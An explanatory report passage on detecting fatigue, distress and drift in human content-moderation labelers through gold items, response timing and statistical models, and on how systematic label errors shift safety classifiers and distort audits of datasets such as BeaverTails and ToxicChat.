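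A labeler whose accuracy drops to 80% sets off this alarm after about 27 gold items on average, or roughly three hours of work. A labeler at 90% accuracy takes about 120 gold items, more than a shift and a half. A labeler who stays at 95% sets off a false alarm about once every 1,075 gold items, or once in 14 shifts. An employer with 100 such labelers would get about seven false alarms a day.

Most drift alarms could be false if real drift is rare, and it may be. Hata and colleagues could predict crowd workers' long-term accuracy from their first five tasks, which would be hard if most people's accuracy drifted much. If one labeler in 100 drifted on a given day, an alarm that caught that person but also flagged seven of the other 99 would be wrong seven times out of eight.

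### How many gold items it takes

To compare accuracy in the first half of a shift (p₁) with accuracy in the second (p₂), and detect a real difference four times out of five, an employer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

gold items in each half. For a fall from 95% to 90%, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430. The moderator gets 75 gold items a shift, or about 37 in each half, so the employer has to pool about 12 shifts.

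| Accuracy in second half (95% in first) | Gold items needed in each half | Shifts to pool |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 2,200 | 59 |
| 90% | 430 | 12 |
| 85% | 140 | 4 |
| 80% | 72 | 2 |
| 72% | 37 | 1 |

A single shift can therefore reveal only a large drop in accuracy, from 95% to about 72%. Pooling 12 of a labeler's shifts shows whether they tend to get worse in the afternoon, but the average will hide a single bad afternoon. Pooling 12 labelers over one shift takes the same number of gold items and shows whether the team declines, but not which labelers do.

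A gradual decline is even harder to detect. If accuracy falls steadily from 95% at the start of the shift to 90% at the end, the two halves average 93.75% and 91.25%. Detecting that difference by comparing the halves would take about 1,740 gold items in each. A regression would take about 2,600 in total, or 35 shifts' worth.

Many employers use more gold than this. According to *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016), employers on crowdsourcing sites typically make 10% to 30% of questions gold, often choosing the share by gut instinct. At 20%, the employer would need only three shifts to detect the fall from 95% to 90%, but labelers would spend a fifth of their time on items whose answers the employer already knows.

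Matching the queue's mix also leaves few harmful gold items, only seven or eight per shift in the example. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of harmful items caught takes 196 harmful gold items in each half of the shift, or about 52 shifts of data.

If a labeler stops reading and approves everything, their overall score on gold items falls only from 95% to 90%, a drop that takes 12 shifts to detect. Their results on the harmful gold items would reveal the problem the same day, because someone who normally catches 80% of those items has less than a 1 in 100 chance of missing three in a row.

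The employer can therefore cut the wait from 52 shifts to about 10 by making half of the gold items harmful. This would also raise the share of harmful items in the whole queue from 10% to 12%, which is probably too small a change to affect how the labeler judges borderline items. But the labeler would see about 30 more harmful items every shift.

### Models of changing attention

Statistical models can extract more information from the same gold items if their assumptions about how people drift are right. One kind treats the labeler as either attentive or inattentive at any moment. This state cannot be observed directly, so the model updates its probability after each gold answer.

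Suppose there is a 5% chance that a labeler is inattentive, that attentive labelers get 95% of gold items right and that inattentive ones guess and get 50% right. After one wrong answer, the chance that the labeler is inattentive rises to 34%. If the next answer is also wrong, it rises to 84%, and if the next answer is right, it falls to 22%. (This ignores the small chance that the labeler's state changes between the two gold items.)

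Inattentive moderators may not guess at random, though. If they always click "harmless", they will get every harmless gold item right, so only the harmful ones can reveal their inattention. If attentive moderators miss 20% of harmful gold items, one miss raises the probability that a moderator is inattentive from 5% to 21%, two in a row raise it to 57%, and three to 87%. With seven or eight harmful gold items a shift, three take about three hours to appear.

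Bragg and colleagues built a model of this type into software that decides, at each step, whether to give a worker a gold question or a real one, or to dismiss the worker. The software gains one point for each right answer and loses points for each wrong one. The penalty depends on the accuracy the employer wants, and is nine points for a 90% target. In tests that included real Mechanical Turk workers, the software earned up to 111% more points than common fixed policies, partly because it tested workers less often once they had proved reliable.

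The model also assumes that a worker who has lapsed never recovers. This may be reasonable for a crowdsourcing site, where some people pretend to be careful until the testing stops. It is much less reasonable for a moderator who has just watched a video of a murder and may recover after half an hour away from the screen.

Other models let accuracy move gradually. In *Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014), each worker has a hidden level x that depends partly on its previous value:

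x(now) = c + φ·x(before) + random noise

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The constant c raises or lowers the level, and φ controls how long a change lasts. With c = 0.3 and φ = 0.9, x settles around 3 (95% accuracy). If a lapse knocks x down to 0 (50% accuracy), the worker's accuracy recovers to about 83% after seven items. Recovery would take longer with φ closer to 1.

Jung and colleagues tested the model on 63 crowd workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries, with an average of 163 labels each. They fitted it to each worker's first ten answers and predicted whether each later answer would be right. For most workers, these predictions were better than those based on the worker's average accuracy so far. Discarding the model's least certain predictions raised the accuracy of the rest from 65% to 82%, but the same step did not improve predictions from the simple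 average.

These researchers knew whether every previous answer was right, whereas an employer with 5% gold items can check only one answer in 20. A lapse that fades within seven items would usually be over before the next gold item arrived. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease explored using scarce gold items either at the start to train the model or periodically to update it. To detect drift, an employer needs at least some gold items later in the shift.

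Changes in accuracy can also be tracked without gold items. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, used a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about a labeler's current accuracy, shifts each one slightly at every step and gives more weight to those that fit the latest labels. The filter tracked changes in accuracy quite well and produced better labels than a majority vote of all the labelers.

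Jung and colleagues point out that Donmez's team tested the method only in simulations, which assumed that accuracy wanders at random with no tendency to return to normal. The real workers Jung's team studied didn't behave that way. Without gold items, the method also has to infer the right answers from the labels themselves, so it can't detect a drift that all the labelers share.

### Accuracy curves of real labelers

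Mou and colleagues looked for drift in CIFAR-10H, a dataset of labels from 2,571 crowd workers who sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. Each worker labeled 200 photographs in a recorded order, mixed with 10 attention checks. Because the correct category of every photograph is known, the researchers could score every label and see what the checks had missed.

Average accuracy was 94.9%. Eighteen of the 2,571 workers, fewer than 1%, lost more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 photographs and the second 100. If every worker had a steady accuracy of 95%, chance would produce only one or two drops that large. Workers with lower accuracy have noisier scores, though, and could add a few more. Counting the workers who improved by more than 10 points would give a better estimate of how many drops were due to chance.

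Harder photographs can't explain the drops, since other workers stayed accurate on the same ones. Nine of the 18 passed the attention checks, which required at least 75% right answers. Mou and colleagues describe three of the 18 in detail:

| Worker | Attention checks passed (of 10) | Accuracy over the session |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 6 | Nearly perfect for about 120 photographs, then a sharp decline |
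| 1004 | 9 | A drop to about 15% around photographs 100 to 120, then a full recovery |
| 54 | 8 | Improvement, a long stretch near 100%, then a decline and partial recovery |

Worker 1004 must have stopped paying attention almost completely, since guessing would give 10% accuracy. With one check per 20 trials, only about one check would fall within the lapse, and a careful worker might also get one wrong, so no reasonable alarm based on the checks would have caught it. Comparing the two halves of the session did catch it, but only because the researchers could use all 200 answers.

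The curves also show why one method isn't enough. A regression would detect worker 454's decline but would describe worker 1004 poorly, because that worker's accuracy recovered.

Mou and colleagues built software that chooses, for each photograph, between its own answer and that of a simulated worker whose accuracy follows one of these curves. Software that took the time into account used its own answers more often when the worker's accuracy dropped. For worker 454's curve, this raised combined accuracy from 90.4% to about 93.8%.

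Most of the gain came from learning the curve in advance. Withholding all information about whether the worker's recent answers were right lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. An employer rarely knows in advance when a labeler will lapse, so feedback from gold items should matter more in practice. When the researchers added a temporary drop that the software had not seen in training, feedback raised accuracy by up to 0.58 points.

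Mou and colleagues also warn that software can't detect a worker's recovery if it rarely collects answers from that worker. An employer would have the same problem if it took a moderator off a queue after an alarm and never tested them again.

### What timing adds

Every item has a response time, while only one in twenty has a trusted answer. Timing can therefore reveal much smaller changes within a single shift. Items differ greatly in how long they take, so the employer should compare each response with the typical time for the same item:

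relative time = ln(seconds taken) − ln(median seconds other labelers took)

If these values have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 750 items in each half of the shift are enough to detect a 9% change in speed. But a change in speed is only a hint that accuracy may have changed.

Practice can also make people faster without making them less accurate, as happened with Hata's workers. Abdulmumin and colleagues likewise found no link between speed and agreement. Checking a labeler's speed the next morning can help tell practice from haste. A labeler who sped up through practice should still be fast, while one who was rushing because of tiredness should start slowly again. This check can fail if the labeler was hurrying to meet the daily quota.

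Very fast answers are a stronger signal than a gradual speedup. Bragg and colleagues describe a research team that dismissed workers who answered three or more questions in under three seconds each. Combining this rule with gold questions worked better than either alone. A fixed cutoff suits questions of similar length, but moderators may see a 300-word post followed by a familiar spam message they can recognize in a second. The cutoff should depend on item length, and the employer should check whether the labeler's fast answers on gold items are wrong.

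Pauses are harder to interpret. A long one may mean the labeler is upset, thinking carefully, reading the policy or waiting for a video to load. Distress could also shorten response times, if the labeler clicks quickly to make a video go away. A distressed labeler might be unusually slow on some severe items and unusually fast on others, but have a normal average response time. The employer would have to look at how much the times vary to notice this.

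Long runs of the same label can be a sign of autopilot, but they are common when most items are harmless. If labels followed one another at random, the average run would have a length of

1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

where pᵢ is the share of each label. With 90% harmless items this is about 5.6, compared with 2 when the labels are evenly split. A careful moderator with 1,500 items will produce about six runs of 30 or more "harmless" labels in a single shift. A run of 30 very fast "harmless" labels would be more suspicious, particularly if other labelers flagged some of the same items.

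Timing data is most useful for deciding which labels to check. After a streak of suspiciously fast answers, the software can add a few more gold items, and the employer can have someone review the labels from that stretch. The extra gold items shouldn't count toward the drift estimate, because they appear when the labeler is more likely to be wrong and would make average accuracy look worse than it is.

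Labelers will adapt if the employer penalizes speed alone. Someone who knows that a three-second answer triggers a warning can decide in two seconds and wait before submitting.

### Telling distress from fatigue

A drift alarm late in the afternoon doesn't show whether the labeler is tired or upset, because a labeler who has worked longer has usually also seen more severe material. An employer can separate the two effects by randomizing when the severe items appear.

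Suppose that severe material lowers accuracy by two points while a labeler is working on it, and that accuracy is two points lower in the afternoon than in the morning. On randomly chosen days the labeler gets the severe items in the morning, and on other days in the afternoon. The gold items would then show this pattern:

| | Morning accuracy | Afternoon accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Severe items in the morning | 93% | 93% |
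| Severe items in the afternoon | 95% | 91% |

The labeler doesn't seem to tire at all on the first kind of day but seems to tire badly on the second. Averaging over both kinds recovers the true effects. Accuracy falls from 94% in the mornings to 92% in the afternoons, and from 94% on mild work to 92% on severe work.

The employer can do the same within a shift by shuffling severe items among mild ones and adding recent exposure to the regression:

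ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b₁·(hours worked) + b₂·(severe items among the last 20)

Fatigue should make b₁ negative, and distress should make b₂ negative. Recent exposure is a better measure here than the day's running total, because the total rises almost in step with the hours worked. To study the effect of the total, the employer would have to vary the share of severe items from day to day.

Time since the last break is also worth recording. Mou and colleagues describe a study that compared the first drafts of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists with the versions senior staff approved. The drafts needed more changes as the day went on and fewer after the midday break, but this improvement was smaller late in the week. If a moderator's accuracy followed the same pattern on days with only mild material, fatigue would be the likely cause.

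To detect a five-point difference in accuracy, the employer needs about 430 gold items that follow severe material and 430 that follow mild material. Lower accuracy after severe items could also come from contrast with them, but that should mainly affect borderline items. A distressed labeler who has stopped paying attention would also get obvious items wrong.

Changes in pay can also disrupt the comparison. Yin and Chen write in *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions* that the quality of crowd work can change during a session because of learning, boredom, or changes in pay. An employer that offers a bonus in the afternoon should offer it on both kinds of day.

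Hidden repeats are another test for drift, and they don't need expert answers. The employer shows an item early in the shift and again later, after a stretch of mild content for some items and severe content for others. The employer should disguise the repeats and leave them out of any count of how often each label occurs, as Zamaraeva and colleagues did.

Suppose a moderator labels 75 items a second time and changes 15 of the labels. If the changes are random, about half should go from "harmful" to "harmless" and half the other way. Chance is an unlikely explanation if at least 12 of the 15 go in the same direction (p = 0.04). If that happens only after stretches of severe material, the severe material is probably the cause. If it happens equally after mild stretches, fatigue or learning is more likely. A consistent shift doesn't show which label is right, so the employer needs gold items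 to determine that.

All of these methods look for changes over hours or days, so they will miss a labeler who has grown numb over two years if that labeler's accuracy stays the same throughout the day.

### When the gold items are the problem

Labelers can learn to recognize gold items that come up repeatedly. With 75 gold items a shift, a set of 500 lasts less than seven shifts. To pool 12 shifts without repeating items, the employer needs 900. Once labelers recognize the gold items, their gold scores stay high even if they label everything else carelessly. According to Bragg and colleagues, workers on crowdsourcing sites have even written programs that answer the gold questions correctly and guess the rest.

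Gold items can also be too easy. If every harmful gold item shows a beheading or a swastika, a labeler who has become more lenient about harassment will still get them all right. The set needs borderline items too, but experts disagree on these, so a reasonable solution is to choose ones that the written policy clearly settles. Some items should test the category and severity of a violation, where a labeler who looks away is most likely to make mistakes.

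Some gold answers will be wrong. If 5% of them are wrong in a yes/no task, a labeler who is really 95% accurate will appear to be 90.5% accurate. Errors spread evenly over the shift lower the score without creating false drift. A policy change in the middle of a shift is a bigger problem, because labelers who follow the new rule will suddenly seem to be failing when scored against the old gold answers. If everyone's accuracy on the same items drops at the same time, the employer should check the gold answers before blaming fatigue.

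*Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent, describes how to maintain a set of gold items. The system picks candidates partly by looking at how accurate workers answered them, and it removes items that are old or too subjective. This saves expert time, but if accurate workers have all become more lenient, the system could promote their lenient answers to gold, making the drift harder to detect. Experts should therefore still review a sample, and they should take breaks too, because they see the same material.

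### Extra exposure, and who pays for an alarm

Harmful gold items expose labelers to material that has already been labeled. If gold items replace ordinary ones within a fixed quota and have the same share of harmful items as the queue, each labeler still sees about 150 harmful items a shift. But the team needs about 5% more working hours to clear the same queue, so its total exposure also rises by about 5%. If half of the gold items are harmful, each labeler sees about 180 harmful items a shift, 20% more.

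An employer can avoid the extra exposure from gold items by auditing ordinary work afterward. A reviewer judges a random sample of the labeler's items again without seeing the original labels, so the labeler has no gold items to recognize. However, the reviewer now has to look at the harmful items, and the results arrive too late to catch drift the same day. If the employer does use harmful gold items, it can choose written threats over videos of violence, though this makes it harder to measure labelers' accuracy on the most disturbing material.

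Randomizing the order of severe items keeps labelers from preparing for the worst material or getting it over with, though their total exposure stays the same. They should at least be able to pause whenever they want, and the software should record the pauses so that the employer can take them into account.

The employer's response to an alarm matters more than the formula that triggers it. An alarm could lead to a break, a switch to a milder queue and a second look at the last few hours of labels. It could also lead to a lost bonus, and some moderators depend on bonuses for most of their pay. Labelers would then lose money because a video upset them, and false alarms would put about seven out of every 100 careful labelers at the same risk each day. Labelers would also have a reason to work more slowly on anything that looked like a test.

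Mou and colleagues warn that records of a person's accuracy over time could be used to monitor individual workers. They recommend using the records only to decide whether the person or the software should handle a case, and letting the person overrule the software. For moderators, a wellbeing team could receive the alarms about individuals, while managers see only team averages and the list of items to review.

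Some employers may also want to track labelers' moods. In Mortágua's master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (2025), software assigned work to simulated labelers according to their mood, fatigue and past accuracy, and the labelers made fewer errors. However, Mortágua built the effects of mood and fatigue into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how much they matter for real people. With real labelers, the system would also need them to tell their employer how they feel several times a day, even though they could lose work for reporting a bad mood.

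## How labeling errors reach safety classifiers

Some wrong labels will get past the gold items and the alarms and into the data used to train a safety classifier. If the errors are random, they mostly waste data, and the developer can compensate by collecting more. If they consistently favor one label over another, the classifier learns a different rule from the one in the written policy, and collecting more labels with the same bias only teaches it that rule more precisely.

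### How leniency moves the decision line

During training, a classifier typically learns to estimate the chance that an item carries a "harmful" label, and it flags the item if that chance is above one half. Suppose labelers miss a share a of harmful items and wrongly flag a share b of harmless ones. Among items that look alike to the classifier, let q be the share that the policy calls harmful. Labelers flag 1 − a of those and b of the rest, so the share labeled harmful is

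(1 − a)·q + b·(1 − q) = b + (1 − a − b)·q

With a = 0.30 and b = 0.02, the probability that a post is labeled harmful is 0.02 + 0.68q, which is above one half only when q is above 0.48 / 0.68, or about 71%. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will therefore let through a kind of post that is harmful under the policy two times out of three.

If labelers err equally often in both directions, the decision threshold stays at 50%, but choosing the best classifier takes more data. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that random errors preserve the expected order of candidate classifiers, so the best one still looks best on average. However, with an error rate of a, the differences between candidates shrink to 1 − 2a of their true size, and the data needed to detect them grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2a)². That is 1.6 times as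 much data with 10% random errors, 2.8 times with 20% and 25 times with 40%.

The table applies the formula to the labeler from the earlier examples, who has a d′ of 2.56 and a criterion of 0, and to the same labeler after several possible changes.

| Labeler | Harmful items missed (a) | Harmless items flagged (b) | Classifier flags items whose true chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10% | 10% | 50% |
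| Criterion rises to 0.1 | 12% | 8% | 52% |
| Criterion rises to 0.5 | 22% | 4% | 62% |
| Criterion falls to −0.5 | 4% | 22% | 38% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1.8 | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| Clicks "harmless" unseen on 10% of items | 19% | 9% | 57% |

A rise of about 0.1 in the criterion would explain the decline over Beck and colleagues' 50 tweets. Even if every label came from the end of the batch, when labelers were tired, a rise that small would barely change the classifier. A rise of 0.5 would matter, but how much depends on how many items have a true chance of harm between 50% and 62%. Few spam messages fall in that range, but plenty of borderline harassment probably does.

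The formula also assumes that labelers miss all harmful items equally often. A labeler whose criterion has risen mostly misses the milder ones, so the damage would be greater for borderline posts than the table suggests, and smaller for blatant ones.

### Moving the threshold back

A developer who knows a and b can correct the shift without relabeling anything. In the example with a = 0.30 and b = 0.02, an item with an even chance of being harmful has a 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.36 chance of being labeled harmful, so the classifier should flag everything it scores above 36% instead of 50%. This works because the errors compress the scores without changing their order.

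*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, by Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, shows that developers training on bad labels can still do well on two measures of quality without knowing the labels' error rates. Balanced error is the average of the share of harmful items missed and the share of harmless items flagged. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Developers who know the error rates can correct other measures too.

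Menon and colleagues also estimate the error rates from a classifier's scores. A certainly harmless item has a chance b of being labeled harmful, and a certainly harmful one has a chance 1 − a, so the lowest score estimates b and the highest estimates 1 − a. But labelers usually do better on obvious items than on subtle ones, so these estimates will make them look more accurate than they are. Gold items that match the real queue give more reliable estimates.

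Developers who set the threshold by a limit on false alarms have a similar problem. According to *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021), a classifier tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate on mislabeled data can have a much lower actual rate, which means it catches less harm than the limit would allow. For example, if the same lenient labelers review 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful, they mark 912 items harmless, including 30 that are harmful. A 5% limit permits about 46 flags among the 912. If the classifier correctly flags 24 of the 30, only 22 flags are left for the items that really are harmless, so the actual false-alarm rate is about 2.5%.

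### Errors that depend on the item

Moving the threshold works only if a, the share of violations that labelers miss, and b, the share of harmless items they label as violations, are the same for every kind of item. Suppose that labelers who look away from violent videos miss 40% of the violations in them, such as a caption that praises the attacker, but miss only 10% of violations elsewhere, and that b is 2% for all items. To flag items with a true chance of harm above 50%, the threshold should be 31% for violent videos and 46% for everything else. A developer who uses 46% everywhere will flag a violent video only if its true chance of harm is above 76%. If labelers missed 55% of the violations in violent videos, even a certain violation would have only a 45% chance of being labeled as one, and the classifier would never flag a violent video.

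The developer could use a separate cutoff for each kind of item, but would have to know in advance which kinds upset labelers and have enough gold items for each. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that when errors depend on both the item and its true label, noisy labels are not enough without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

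Errors at the end of a shift are easier to deal with as long as items arrive in random order, because fatigue then affects every kind of item equally and the developer can use the average error rates. But if a platform sends live streams mostly to the late shift, the classifier will learn a more lenient rule for live streams.

Some items are harder to label than others, but that alone does not shift a classifier's decision boundary. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers errors whose rate varies from item to item but does not depend on the true label. If labelers get confusing items wrong 30% of the time, whether the items are harmful or harmless, a classifier with enough data still learns the right rule.

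*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments and found a bias of this kind in the models' labels. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups. People say "you" more often deep in a reply thread, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies under Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points under the crowd's.

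Yue and Vance prove that errors unrelated to a comment's place in the thread can only shrink such a trend, by the same factor 1 − a − b as in the formula. The standard correction therefore divides by that factor. Here it more than doubled the false trend, to 2.02 points per level, because it magnified the model's mistakes too. Haiku doesn't get tired or upset, but the same arithmetic would apply to a team of labelers who make more errors on one kind of content because it upsets them.

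### What majority voting can and cannot fix

Developers often collect several labels per item and keep the most common one. According to Wallace, Cai and colleagues, this is the most popular way to combine labels, and the best when the labelers are unbiased experts.

If three labelers each miss 20% of harmful items and their misses are independent, a majority vote misses an item only when at least two of them do. The chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. If tiredness makes all three miss the same items, the vote still misses 20%, so paying for the two extra labels doesn't reduce the misses.

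Suppose each labeler misses 5% of harmful items when fresh and 35% when tired, and is tired for half of the items. If all of them are tired for the same half, a majority vote misses 14% of harmful items with three labelers and 9% with nine. If their tired stretches fall on different items at random, the vote misses 10% with three labelers and only 2% with nine. Real labelers would probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Giving each labeler the items in a different order takes almost no extra work and achieves most of the reduction in missed items that comes from spreading out the tired stretches.

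Majority voting reduces a bias that labelers share but doesn't remove it. Suppose three lenient labelers each miss 30% of harmful items and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. Their majority vote misses 22% of harmful items and wrongly flags almost no harmless ones. A classifier trained on the votes then flags items whose probability of being harmful is above 64%, instead of 71% with a single labeler. For items that most labelers get wrong, voting increases the error rate. If each labeler misses 60% of coded threats, a vote of three misses 65%.

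When most labelers share an attitude, it can bias their majority vote, just as shared tiredness can. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that crowd workers' politics, personality and sexist attitudes affected both their accuracy on misogynistic tweets and how many tweets they tagged as hateful.

### Training on labels with known errors

Researchers can test the theory by corrupting labels on purpose. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a small model to sort short messages, for example by which department should handle a support ticket. With clean labels, it got 86.9% of 1,065 test items right. They then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones.

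| Wrong training labels | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, chosen at random | 0.2 points (could be chance) |
| 20%, chosen at random | 3.4 points |
| 40%, chosen at random | 8.7 points |
| 20%, always the most confusable wrong answer | 7.4 points |

The random errors hurt the model about as much as the theory predicts. With 20% of labels wrong, training takes 2.8 times as much data, so the model should do about as well as one trained on 36% of the clean data. Khan and Misri trained one on 35%, and it scored 82.7%, compared with 83.5% for the model trained on the noisy labels. The match may be partly coincidence, since the theory covers yes/no labels and many of these questions had more options.

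The systematic errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones at the same rate. Each result comes from a single training run, though, and the researchers may have exaggerated the gap by using the test items to work out which answers were most confusable. They didn't test errors that always named the same implausible answer, so it isn't clear whether consistency or plausibility caused the extra damage. A language model wrote and labeled all the messages, none of which were harmful content.

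Real human mistakes seem to behave more like systematic errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, withstood artificial label errors but got substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the item being labeled.

*Annotation Sensitivity*, by Kern and colleagues, used labels from real people. The researchers trained a separate BERT model on the hate-speech labels from each of five task formats, the same formats in which Beck and colleagues later looked for order effects. Labelers called between 26.8% and 33.5% of the tweets hate speech, depending on the format. Yet all five models had an AUC between 0.794 and 0.806 when tested on labels from all the formats, as the formula would lead one to expect, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and not on where the line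 falls.

The models also agreed with one another more than the labelers did. On a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, the majority labels from different formats agreed at 0.48 to 0.60, while the models' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. Training seems to have averaged out much of the labelers' inconsistency, but the models still disagreed about a fair number of tweets. A small difference in the labeling screens can therefore determine whether a platform flags a given post.

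The models for offensive language scored worse on test labels from people who answered that question in their second pass through 50 tweets than on labels from people who answered it in their first. Kern and colleagues suspect that tired labelers gave worse answers in the second pass, although they did not measure tiredness. If they are right, fatigue lowered the same models' scores by making the test labels less accurate.

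### When the test labels are wrong too

In that case, errors in the test set made the models look worse than they were. When the training data contains the same kind of error, the test overstates how well a model works. Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful posts, 30 of which are coded threats that the labelers marked as harmless. A classifier trained on the same labelers' work catches the other 70 and misses the threats, so it appears to catch every harmful post when it catches only 70%. A better classifier that flags all 100 would seem to raise 30 false alarms, and a developer comparing the two would probably release the worse one.

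According to *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), errors in test labels are at least as harmful as errors in training labels, but researchers have paid them much less attention.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the usual test can overstate a toxicity classifier's performance. That test treats the raters' majority answer as correct. By that standard, the best published model had an AUC of 0.95 on a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit. The paper instead examined how well a classifier would match each individual rater.

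Raters sometimes contradict themselves, so the researchers first estimated how often a label differs from the answer that rater would usually give. Some raters had seen the same comment twice, which produced about 100,000 repeated ratings. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability f, two of their ratings of the same comment differ with probability 2f(1 − f). The average f was 12%, which implies that about 21% of repeated labels would differ, a rate in the same range as in Zamaraeva and colleagues' repeated-labeling study.

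Raters don't always label consistently, so classifiers were scored against each rater's usual answers. A perfect predictor of the majority answer got an AUC of only 0.73, and a real model's AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

Most of the fall from 0.95 to 0.73 comes from people who consistently disagree about what is toxic, not from careless labels. Gordon and colleagues removed the inconsistency in people's labels before calculating the 0.73. If they had left it in, the perfect predictor would have scored 0.70. A platform with a detailed policy would count some of the disagreement as error, but the dataset can't show how much.

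The method would also miss numbness because it treats a rater's usual answer as that rater's true view. A labeler who now lets every cruel joke through would appear to have a stable opinion. If the whole team had changed in the same way, the adjusted score would show no problem.

### Audits of published safety datasets

Some of the public datasets that developers use to train and test safety classifiers contain label errors. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 11 datasets built from popular benchmarks, including the Jigsaw comments. They found and fixed label errors in 6.16% of the items on average, and models trained on the corrected labels performed better.

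The effect of a 6% labeling error rate depends on the kind of error. Errors spread evenly over harmful and harmless items would not move the classifier's decision threshold, but offsetting them would take about 30% more data. But if a fifth of a dataset is harmful and all of the errors are missed harm, labelers have missed 31% of the harmful items, and the classifier flags only items with a true chance of harm above 72%.

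*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models argue over whether a chatbot's answer breaks a written policy and another model decides. Three people reviewed each case where the system disagreed with a dataset's label, and the researchers changed the label only if all three sided with the system. They changed 14.67% of the labels in their sample of BeaverTails, a set of human-labeled questions and answers, and 14.44% in ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations.

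The new labels changed the classifiers' scores considerably:

| Classifier | BeaverTails accuracy, before → after | ToxicChat accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 80% → 89% | 66% → 77% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50% → 63% | 69% → 77% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 57% → 71% | 66% → 78% |
| CourtGuard (its best version) | 75% → 89% | 72% → 86% |

On ToxicChat, gpt-oss-safeguard went from three points behind Llama Guard 4 to one point ahead, so a developer choosing between them would have reached a different conclusion from the same conversations.

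However, the audit favors CourtGuard. Nobody looked at cases in which it agreed with a wrong label, so every correction raised its score. Suleymanov and colleagues also point out that many of the changed labels weren't mistakes. Some ToxicChat conversations had an empty reply, which can't break a rule about replies even if the user's message was toxic. The 14% figures therefore mix errors with differences between policies.

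Image datasets have wrong labels too. *VModA* (2025) reviewed datasets of pornography, violent protest, blood and hateful memes, checking images that at least three AI models labeled differently from the original. Some of the datasets' publishers have confirmed some of the errors. For ethical reasons, only three of the researchers looked at the pornographic and violent images. These images are the most likely to distress labelers, but the reviewers had no record of how the original labelers felt, so distress is only one of many possible causes of the errors.

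### How developers build classifiers in 2026

Developers now depend less on large new batches of human labels because some classifiers read the rules when they run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy with each item it judges, so a developer can change the policy without relabeling old posts. A tired labeler can't distort these rules, since the model reads them directly. But the developer still needs labeled examples to check whether the model applies the rules correctly, and any gap in the policy now affects every relevant decision.

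Language models also produce many of the labels. *PolyGuard* (2025), a project on moderation in 17 languages, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to create the answer key for two of its test sets, once under each of two safety policies. Khan and Misri's data went through a second check, in which a model picked an answer without seeing the intended one. This removes many errors, but not those made in both passes. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested over-flagged the word "you," so a vote among them would probably have kept the bias. Using models avoids fatigue, but their errors can be as consistent as those of a numb team of human labelers.

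Human labels from past years also remain in use. *Aegis2.0* (2025) mentions several moderation models trained on BeaverTails and on WildGuard's training data. The training data for Roblox Guard, described in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), include about 99,000 BeaverTails examples. If fatigue led any BeaverTails labelers to make mistakes, those mistakes are still influencing new classifiers.

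Some developers try to filter out such mistakes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) attributes part of the improvement in Alibaba's classifier to distillation, in which a model learns from another model's judgments, because this removed noisy annotations. The report also describes a "controversial" label for items on which policies differ, which a platform can treat as safe or unsafe. This label keeps some honest disagreement from being counted as error, but it could also hide drift if labelers who have become unsure of themselves start marking clear violations as controversial.

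People now check labels more than they assign them. For *ATBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents act safely, five of the researchers reviewed all 1,000 machine-made items. They changed the safe/unsafe verdict on only five items but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the type of harm. They may have accepted some existing labels that they would not have chosen. Kern and colleagues warn that people who check suggested labels tend to rely on them too much.

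A modest number of good labels can correct much of the error that bad labels introduce. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021), models trained on noisy and clean labels together and then on clean labels alone reached an AUC of about 0.949, regardless of their initial training. Models trained only on clean labels reached about 0.943, so the noisy labels still helped. Yue and Vance propose having a model label everything, having people label a carefully chosen sample, and using that sample to correct the model. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend.

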